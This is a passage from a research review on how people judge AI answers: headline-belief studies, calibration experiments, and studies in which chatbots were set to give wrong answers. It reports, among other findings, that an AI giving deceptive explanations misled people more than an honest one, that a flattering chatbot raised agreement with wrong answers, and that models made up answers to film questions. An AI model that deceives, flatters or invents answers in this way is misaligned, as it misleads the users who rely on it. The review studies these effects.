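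Pennycook and Rand, in *Lazy, not biased*, compared these predictions using the same 802 people as in the third survey above. Each person judged 15 true and 15 false headlines, some favouring Democrats, some favouring Republicans and some with no political content. Among people who preferred Hillary Clinton to Trump, those with higher CRT scores believed pro-Democratic false headlines less (a correlation of −0.25). Among Trump supporters, the correlation between CRT scores and belief in pro-Republican false headlines was −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas the partisan account predicts a positive correlation. In both camps, people with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever side the headlines favoured, and the overall correlation was 0.27. Participants were also better at telling true from false when the headlines suited their own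 politics.

That result is strong evidence against the idea that reflection makes people worse at recognizing false news. Partisanship may still do harm, because it can change how readily people believe a headline without changing how well they discriminate. Sultan and colleagues found that participants were more inclined to accept both true and false headlines when these suited their politics, but were no better or worse at telling them apart. Pfänder and Altay found that people erred mostly by being too sceptical of headlines that favoured their opponents, and were not clearly gullible about those that favoured their own party.

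There is also a little support for the partisan account's original claim. In the analysis by Sultan and colleagues, people with high CRT scores favored congenial headlines somewhat more than people with low scores did, although they were still better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. The effect is small, so Sultan and colleagues advise caution about it. Some large studies have also failed to find it. An earlier analysis by Batailler and colleagues did not find it either, according to *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*.

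Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, measured 15 traits and separated three reasons people believe falsehoods: they are poor at telling true claims from false ones, they accept claims readily in general, or they accept claims more readily when those claims suit their opinions. In one study of political claims and another of claims about COVID-19 vaccines, people with higher CRT scores were better at telling true from false, and people receptive to pseudo-profound sentences were worse. The two tendencies to accept claims readily also explained a good deal of who believed falsehoods, but none of the 15 traits reliably predicted either tendency.

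The "lazy" account describes people's ability to tell true headlines from false fairly well, while partisanship mainly changes how readily they call a headline true. But a low score on the Cognitive Reflection Test isn't enough to show that someone is lazy. Sultan and colleagues point out that nobody is sure what the test measures, and people who do well on it may differ in knowledge or in the clues they use as well as in effort. The time-pressure experiment is better evidence that thinking itself helps, because hurrying people made them worse at telling true headlines from false.

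### False claims written or defended by AI

*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) is an early comparison of tweets by Twitter users with tweets by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The 697 participants read true and false tweets from both sources on subjects such as vaccine safety and climate change, and could not tell which came from the model. They found GPT-3's tweets more believable, whether true or false. They correctly rejected 89% of its false tweets and 92% of those by people, and correctly accepted 84% of its true tweets and 72% of those by people. Subtracting the share of false tweets accepted from the share of true tweets accepted gives 73 points for GPT-3 and 64 for people, so participants told true from false somewhat better when GPT-3 had written the tweets. Much stronger models have long since replaced GPT-3, so the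 percentages are mainly of historical interest.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people judged headlines with the help of an AI system that sometimes called a false headline true, or a true one false. When the system explained a wrong verdict, it moved people's beliefs further in the wrong direction than when it gave the verdict alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. High scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) did not reliably protect people, which differs from the results of the headline studies. People did find an argument less credible when its reasons did not support its conclusion. Lay readers can check for this flaw, but an explanation from a competent liar, or from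 a fluent model that is mistaken, may well pass the check.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, found a more encouraging result in a smaller experiment. They gave 98 people 40 factual claims, such as that the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles. Participants first judged each claim on their own and could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time. The researchers wrote the advice in eight styles. Direct statements of the relevant facts and step-by-step reasoning were associated with the largest gains in accuracy, but even deliberately misleading advice and advice containing absurdities were associated with modest gains. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that people who notice unreliable advice examine the claim more closely.

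Strange advice may simply have made participants more suspicious of every claim. Because 26 of the 40 claims were false, this would have raised their scores without making them any better at telling true from false. Participants also learned after each claim whether they had been right, so they could find out that an adviser was unreliable. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback. Each style of advice also came with its own five claims, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims. Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory.

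Participants most liked the style that offered plausible but tangential context, but it was not one of the two styles associated with the largest gains. If developers had trained a chatbot on these participants' preferences, they might have rewarded a less effective kind of help.

### Headlines and questions the reader cannot answer

Readers already know something relevant to a headline about a president or a television ban. They may have heard the story, or heard that it was false, and they have a rough idea of what presidents do. Reflection seems to draw on their general knowledge of the world. In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand found that people with higher CRT scores gave lower ratings to implausible headlines and higher ratings to plausible ones, as one would expect if they were comparing each headline with what they knew.

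People mostly ask chatbots questions because they don't know the answer. To a parent who asks for the highest safe dose of a medicine for a child with kidney disease, 10 milligrams and 40 milligrams may look equally plausible. The 68% accuracy in headline studies is therefore probably too high an estimate for such questions, especially since people did worse even with headlines when the false ones didn't come from fact-checkers' lists. A wrong dose also has no political slant to arouse suspicion, and the explanation given with it may be logically sound apart from the number.

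## Experiments on how accurate people think AI answers are

Steyvers and colleagues showed participants questions that most of them could not answer themselves, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Other researchers have varied features of the response, such as links to sources or a friendly tone, to see which ones raise trust and whether they raise it for the correct answers.

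### Confidence in answers that readers cannot check

The first experiment had 122 participants in the United States, in three groups. Two groups judged answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. The third group judged short answers to trivia questions by GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o. Each person judged 40 answers. Few probably knew enough to check the multiple-choice answers, since online workers in earlier research got only 35% of similar questions right, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

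The researchers measured the model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer as the probability it assigned to the letter it chose, relative to the other three letters. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants never saw these numbers. The table compares the model's confidence with the participants', using the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, and the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination.

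| Model and questions | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they had higher confidence in the right answer about 59 or 60 times in 100. The model's own confidence would have picked the right one 75 to 78 times. The model's probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached readers through the explanations. (The figures for people may be slightly too low if the researchers counted ties as 0, as their printed formula does.)

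The evidence of excess trust is less uniform. People who read multiple-choice answers were clearly overconfident, but the trivia group's calibration error was only 0.02 higher than the model's. On a version of the measure that counts only excess confidence, the trivia group scored 0.08, compared with 0.22 and 0.23 for the two multiple-choice groups. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that users consistently overestimated all three models, but the trivia result supports this only weakly. The discrimination gap, however, was widest for trivia.

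How much people overtrust the answers also depends on how the researchers picked the questions. They wanted the model's confidence to range fairly evenly from low to high, so they included more hard questions than a random selection would have. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a wider sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who gave its answers an 80% chance of being correct on average would look far too trusting in the experiment but slightly too cautious on the wider sample. But the selection hardly changed PaLM 2's accuracy (50% instead of 51%), so it can't explain why people who read PaLM 2's answers were overconfident.

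Feeling knowledgeable about a topic did not help much either. Among participants who judged GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.60 on that topic, compared with 0.58 for the others. The two groups had similar calibration.

All three models are now old. The same confidence in a more accurate model might be justified, so the amount of excess trust in this experiment is weak evidence of how much people overtrust current chatbots. People's difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones might last longer, because it depends on whether explanations of right and wrong answers look different to a lay reader, but these data can't show whether it has.

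### Longer explanations, contradictions and sources

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation in their second experiment, which had 179 participants. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", in about nine words.

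People were more confident that an answer was correct when its explanation was longer, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, and the data favored no difference by about four to one. The researchers suspect that people read superficially and treated length as a sign of accuracy.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked for features that might be more useful. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants treated contradictions in an explanation as a warning sign and looked for sources to check the details.

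The researchers then asked 308 people to answer difficult questions with the help of responses from "Theta", a fictional language model. The researchers had prepared these responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. Each response gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources.

Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing.

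Sources therefore helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, while explanations mainly made them more willing to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Sources probably helped because readers who open a link no longer have to judge the answer by its appearance. However, Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI search in which people rarely clicked on the links, and recommend providing sources only if they are accurate and relevant. Participants in the Theta experiment were more confident in their own answers when they saw sources, and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Public voting sites are better for testing whether people reward citations they never open.

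Lay readers can notice contradictions without knowing the subject, as with the fallacies in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that the AI systems had produced on their own, so the responses with contradictions may have differed from the others in other ways. This makes the result less certain than the one about sources.

### How sure the AI seems to be

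Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. For all three models, people were more confident in answers that were worded more confidently. At first, the wording did little to help them judge which answers were right, because each question appeared about equally often with each wording, regardless of the model's own confidence.

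The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the rule was "not sure" up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" from there to 75%, and "sure" above that. From the ratings they had already collected, they kept only those in which the wording happened to follow the rule. For example, they left out a rating if GPT-3.5 had 40% confidence in the answer but the participant had read "I am sure".

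In the ratings that remained, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the participants who had read ordinary explanations. The AUC was 0.69 versus 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 versus 0.60 for PaLM 2, and 0.69 versus 0.59 for GPT-4o mini. The calibration error also fell, to 0.15, 0.23 and 0.11, respectively.

This was a simulation, and no participant used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same ratings, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new ratings. Even when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, though, the AUC was 0.65, higher than with ordinary explanations. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models reworded their original explanations to sound more or less sure, and the same kind of matching gave AUCs of 0.68 and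 0.69.

Asking a model to sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to write that it was unsure, it said this was because the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. In a shorter unsure version, it switched to a wrong answer. Rewording an existing explanation should largely avoid this problem, because the model doesn't have to invent reasons for doubt.

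In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers. Matching the wording helped them tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but it didn't make their own answers right more often, because people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Outside an experiment, though, a reader who doubts an answer can ask someone else.

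When an AI does not state its confidence, people form their own impression of how confident it is. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming describe seven experiments with 506 people in total. Participants watched human and AI agents make choices, for example in visual tasks, and judged how confident the agent was in each one. They thought the AI was more confident than the human even when both behaved identically. An earlier version of the paper, *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, also reports that the judgements depended on behavior such as response time. Agents seemed more confident when they answered quickly, according to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*.

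The effect also appeared with general-knowledge questions but was smaller when the agents were judging emotions. In a further test, Colombatto and Fleming manipulated what participants believed about the agents' abilities and traced the effect to those beliefs. People may assume that an AI is sure of its answer before they read it. But participants judged how sure the agent was, not whether it was right, and they watched it make choices without reading any explanations, so the experiments can't show how much this impression adds to trust in a written answer.

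### Medical answers from doctors and from GPT-3

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, later published in *NEJM AI*), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health forum, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers. The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using 30 doctors' answers, 30 GPT-3 answers with high accuracy grades and 30 with low ones.

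Participants in the second experiment each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them, imagining that they were the patient.

| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

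The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers on every line, but the differences could be due to chance. The high-accuracy answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on the first three lines. Hedrih (2025) writes in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* that the high-accuracy answers also beat the low-accuracy ones, but the preprint describes a significant advantage only over the doctors' answers.

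An answer could be classed as "low accuracy" even if no physician had called it inaccurate. Each physician was asked whether the answer was accurate and replied "Yes" (three points), "Maybe" (two) or "No" (one). A total of nine or less counted as low accuracy, so an answer with one "Yes" and three "Maybes" would qualify. Of the 150 answers, 66 were classed as low accuracy, and the experiments used 30 of these.

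The four physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In an additional test, physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six others who did not know the source found no significant difference. The four physicians may therefore have graded some answers low partly because they knew an AI wrote them. If so, the lay participants made a smaller mistake in accepting those answers than the study's title suggests.

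The doctors' answers were not a very demanding standard either. Hedrih points out that doctors on such forums tend to be volunteers and may not give the best answers they can. One HealthTap answer, about taping fingers for American football, has several typing errors and is hard to follow. Participants rated the doctors' answers 3.97 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 4.58 and 4.48 for the two kinds of GPT-3 answer. All three kinds averaged 40 to 47 words, so length probably doesn't explain the preference for GPT-3, and clarity is a more likely explanation.

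Comparing the two sets of GPT-3 answers better shows how well participants could tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. They called 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, for an AUC of about 0.54. This figure is probably too low, because a yes-or-no question hides finer differences in confidence and the accuracy grades were rough. Still, if most of the low-accuracy answers really were faulty, participants accepted most of the faulty ones as valid.

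Participants could not tell whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. In the first experiment they guessed correctly about half the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly labeled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more when these were labeled as a doctor's, but that label had no clear effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers.

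### A friendly tone and the decision to check

None of these participants could look up answers with a search engine of their choice as part of the task. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people do so. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, seeing the answer of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 before answering each one. Three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. Half the participants had a neutral chatbot and half had a warm one, which gave the same answers reworded, with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and an offer of more help at the end. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

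With the warm chatbot, the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases agreement when the chatbot is wrong. But the odds that people agreed with a right answer were also 1.9 times as high (p = 0.057). Only the first result is statistically significant, and both are so close to the usual threshold that this difference in significance is not evidence that the effects differ. Warmth seems more likely to have made people somewhat more willing to agree with any answer, though this is also uncertain because the effect across all answers was not significant (p = 0.077).

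Warmth had no clear effect on how often people chose the right option or on whether they checked. The first result is consistent with people agreeing more often with the chatbot's wrong answers, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit such sites. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people had before the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who had just found several errors in the chatbot's answers might well report less trust, so checking could also have lowered trust.

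People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. For example, many sources say that elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognize themselves in a mirror, but dolphins had done so earlier. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

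Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they would have to install the extension, so the 199 who stayed may not be typical. The researchers also needed questions that the chatbot would get wrong. They had planned to use ones that two AI systems had both answered badly on a public voting site, but newer models could answer most of these, so they wrote five of the six questions themselves. If current models mainly fail where the web is also misleading, readers will find the remaining errors harder to catch by searching.

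### Trust in every answer and trust in the right ones

The table shows which feature each experiment varied and what it did to overall trust and to discrimination.

| Study | Feature | Overall trust | Telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Ordinary explanations | Too high for multiple choice, less clearly for trivia | Slightly better than chance |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Longer explanations | Higher | No better |
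| Steyvers and colleagues | Wording matched to the model's confidence | Closer to actual accuracy | Better, in a simulation |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanations | Higher for right and wrong answers | No sign that they reduced reliance on wrong answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Clickable sources | Higher for right answers, lower for wrong ones | Better |
| Shekar and colleagues | Doctor or GPT-3, high or low accuracy | High for all answers | Poor, if the physicians' grades are sound |
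| Yazan and colleagues | Friendly tone | Probably higher | No clear effect |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Human or AI with the same behavior | AI seemed surer of itself | Not measured |

Length and friendliness mostly seem to raise people's trust in an answer whether it is right or wrong. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a cue with some connection to correctness, such as a working source or an honest expression of doubt.

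None of these experiments can give a general figure for excess trust, because the researchers decided how many answers would be wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, went furthest by choosing only questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice were correct far less often than people without it, yet they were nearly twice as confident. This is strong evidence of misplaced trust, but because the advice was never right, the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted good advice more.

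## Experiments on whether people adopt wrong AI answers

Some experiments measure whether people use an AI's answers, while confidence ratings only measure what people think of them. Participants answer questions with access to an AI, and researchers record whether they submit its answer as their own. The researchers also control when the AI is wrong, so they can measure how much a wrong answer lowers participants' accuracy.

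### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers. Each person worked on seven problems from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which includes the bat-and-ball problem. An optional chat window with GPT-4o appeared beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short justification. It behaved normally on any other subject.

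The first experiment took place in a laboratory. Of the 359 participants, 121 had no chatbot and 238 had one.

| | No chatbot | Correct chatbot | Faulty chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | – | 54% | 53% |
| Followed its answer, once opened | – | 93% | 80% |
| Answered correctly, over all problems | 46% | 71% | 32% |

People who asked the chatbot for help adopted four out of five of its wrong answers. They adopted its correct answers only slightly more often, even though the problems require only simple arithmetic and logic.

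Many of the people who followed the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, because it was the answer that comes to mind first, and people without a chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of how often the chatbot misled people. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 points over all problems, although people opened the chat on only 53% of them. Assuming it had no effect when people left the chat closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they opened it. By this rough estimate, about a third of the wrong answers that people adopted were on problems they would otherwise have got right.

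People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77% at the end of the task compared with 65% for people without it. Their accuracy rose too, but only from 46% to about 51% across correct and faulty advice combined. Those who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for confidence after every answer. It averaged 82% with the chatbot available and 78% without, and was practically the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, each ten-point increase in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

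### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, all 485 participants could use the chatbot on every problem except one, which served as a comparison. About half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. Without the chatbot, time pressure cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, time pressure cut accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was correct and from 20% to 12% when it was faulty.

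In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, hurried people did better with correct advice than without it, but hurrying lowered their scores by 13.5 points in both cases. This supports a weaker claim than Shaw and Nave's statement that correct advice buffers the effect of time pressure. There was also no reliable sign that hurrying made people less selective about which advice to follow.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether participants would be more careful if they had a reason to be. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right.

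| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct with correct chatbot | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct with faulty chatbot | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed faulty advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |

Payment and feedback improved people's ability to tell correct advice from faulty advice. People followed slightly more of the correct advice and much less of the faulty advice, so the difference between the two rates grew from 8 points to 35. Greater wariness alone would not explain this, because it would have made people follow less of the correct advice too.

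Even so, people adopted more than half of the faulty answers, and these lowered performance at least as much as before. The paid group did 19 points worse with faulty advice than alone, and the unpaid group did 12 points worse. The paid group's drop was probably larger because it had more right answers to lose. The figures for people working alone are less precise than the others because they rest on one problem per person. Payment and feedback always came together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

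### Who adopted the wrong answers

After the puzzles, participants filled in questionnaires on their trust in AI and their need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Shaw and Nave compared people who adopted a wrong AI answer with people who rejected it and got the problem right. The odds of adopting the wrong answer were more than four times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. They were roughly half as high for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, and about a third as high for each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence.

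The protective traits were less consistent across the separate experiments. In the first, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether people followed faulty advice. In the second, neither need for cognition nor intelligence predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice in general. Trust in AI predicted both outcomes. But people reported their trust after the task, so, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, catching the chatbot's mistakes may have lowered it. It is also unsurprising that intelligence was protective, since intelligent people are more likely to know the right answer to a puzzle before they read a wrong one.

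### Surrender or sensible deference

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3 outside the brain. They contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which someone gives part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps reasoning about the whole.

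However, the experiments did not measure how closely anyone examined an answer. When someone opened the chat and received a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave classified the case by the answer the person then submitted. They counted it as surrender if the person adopted the chatbot's wrong answer (73.2% of cases) and as offloading if the person gave the right answer (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, the person gave a different wrong answer. Someone who worked through the problem, made the usual mistake and then saw the same answer from the chatbot would therefore count as having surrendered. Someone who dismissed the chatbot's answer without a thought, because they already knew the solution, would count as having offloaded.

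The term also suggests a failing, but it is often sensible to believe a source that is usually right. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, made this argument about the test itself before the chatbot experiments. Levy argues that some people answer ten cents to the bat-and-ball problem because they take its wording as a hint from someone they assume to be helpful. People learn most of what they know from others, so deferring in this way can be rational even when it leads to a wrong answer, just as a detective with misleading evidence may rationally name the wrong culprit. Levy also disputes that the problems are easy, citing an experiment where people chose from four options that included the right answer but not the tempting one and still got 27% of the problems wrong. Someone who can't solve a problem has good reason to accept the chatbot's answer.

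Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the other system is more accurate. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the key issue is calibration. The data don't show whether participants were badly calibrated about chatbots in general. Participants knew they were using a chatbot, but nobody had told them it would be wrong half the time.

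Shaw and Nave expected feedback to help settle the question, since people who follow a chatbot only because they think it is accurate should follow it less after seeing it fail. As this explanation predicts, people rejected faulty advice twice as often in the third experiment. Those who kept following it may have had too little evidence to change their minds. Each person had the chatbot for only six problems, and if they opened it for about half of them, as in the other experiments, they would have seen only one or two wrong answers.

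The charge of surrender is plausible because a reader can check a CRT answer with a little arithmetic. Participants given payment and feedback rejected 42% of the faulty answers, compared with 20% for the others, so some of the unpaid participants who accepted faulty answers could probably have done better. "Surrender" describes those people well, but it is less apt for participants who couldn't solve the problem, and the experiments can't show how many there were of each.

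### Film questions that the AI gets wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity by choosing questions on which deferring to the AI would almost never help. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text seldom mentions such details, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, tended to invent an answer. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank, an option that Shaw and Nave had not measured.

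In Study 1a, some participants could ask the model each question, and the rest had no AI. "I don't know" and similar responses made up 36% of answers without the AI and 6% with it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used three recorded answers to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. In that study, the share of "I don't know" was 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

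The later experiments added payment for half of the participants, who gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Studies 3 and 4 both repeated this rule to them at every question, but Study 4 also displayed the AI's answer automatically, as a search engine displays an unrequested summary.

| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
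|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, average confidence among unpaid participants was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. The share of wrong answers rose from 55% to 89%. Roughly half of this increase was matched by a fall in "I don't know" responses and half by a fall in correct answers, so the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on advice, in which people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

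The unpaid groups with the AI scored between 7% and 11%, about what they would have scored by copying every recorded answer. Marcoccia and colleagues describe the 18 recorded answers as incorrect, but their marking list accepts at least two of them, a white uniform and a green turtle, so someone who copied them all would have scored about 11%.

### What payment and unrequested advice changed

Before collecting data, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, but less so with the AI available. None of the three experiments supported the prediction. In Study 3, payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 points without the AI and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Study 2, payment had no significant effect on that share in either group.

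Payment had a clearer effect on how people used the AI. Paid participants asked for its advice on fewer of the six questions than unpaid participants did, averaging 4.9 versus 5.4 in Study 2 and 4.5 versus 5.3 in Study 3. In all three experiments, paid participants with the AI gave more correct answers than unpaid ones, although the advice was the same. Nobody recorded whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. But if payment had led many people to use a search engine, it should also have improved the scores of those without the AI, and it did so only in Study 2.

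Even the paid participants would have done better to answer fewer questions. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Under the rule in Study 2, the average participant would have lost about 7 cents over the six questions without the AI and 38 cents with it. The basic payment for the whole study was £0.30.

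Unrequested advice had about the same effect as requested advice. This may be because participants in Study 3 had asked for advice so often that showing it automatically could hardly increase their exposure. Still, the result matters for people who see an AI answer at the top of their search results without having chosen to consult an AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that, and whether their decisions were sensible depends on what they could know at the time. They saw one plausible answer to each question and got no feedback. The researchers also put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three gave wrong answers about the car that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often got the other questions right,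 so it wasn't foolish to expect a chatbot to know the color of a football kit. The unpaid participants also had nothing to lose by guessing. The experiments do show that people could not tell from the answers that the AI was making them up.

### How the cost depends on the AI's error rate

Suppose a person is right on a share *u* of questions alone, and the AI is right on a share *r*. Someone who adopts every AI answer will be right on a share *r*, so the change in accuracy is *r* − *u*. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the person's, this change has two parts:

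$$r-u=\underbrace{r(1-u)}_{\text{wrong answers corrected}}-\underbrace{(1-r)u}_{\text{right answers lost}}$$

The table applies this to someone who answers 100 questions and would get 46% right alone, as participants without a chatbot did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

| How often the AI is right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
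| 10% | 5 | 41 | −36 |
| 50% | 27 | 23 | +4 |
| 90% | 49 | 5 | +44 |

For someone who gets 28% right alone, as unpaid participants did on the film questions, copying every answer would lower accuracy by 18 percentage points with the first AI, but raise it by 22 points with the second and 62 with the third.

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time, which is close to the point where copying its answers neither helps nor hurts. Overall, people who had the chatbot got 51% correct, compared with 46% for people who did not. The paid group in the third experiment got 64% right alone, so a chatbot that was right half the time could do little to improve their score, and they got 63% right with it.

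With a better chatbot, the main problem could be that people use it too little. Participants in the first experiment were right 71% of the time when the chatbot was correct and 32% when it was faulty. If they had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would have scored about 67%, and they would have lost far more points by not opening the chat than by believing its mistakes. Copying every answer would have given them 90%.

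Copying every AI answer is still not good judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and counts reliance as appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect. By this standard, someone who follows an accurate system on everything is merely complying with it, however well they score. In the table, that person still loses 5 right answers in 100 even when the AI is right 90% of the time. Losing those five matters little in a quiz but could be serious if one of them concerns the dose of a drug.

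Deferring to an AI can make sense for a user, but a rater who approves every answer gives the developer no information about which ones to correct.

### From planted errors to ordinary use

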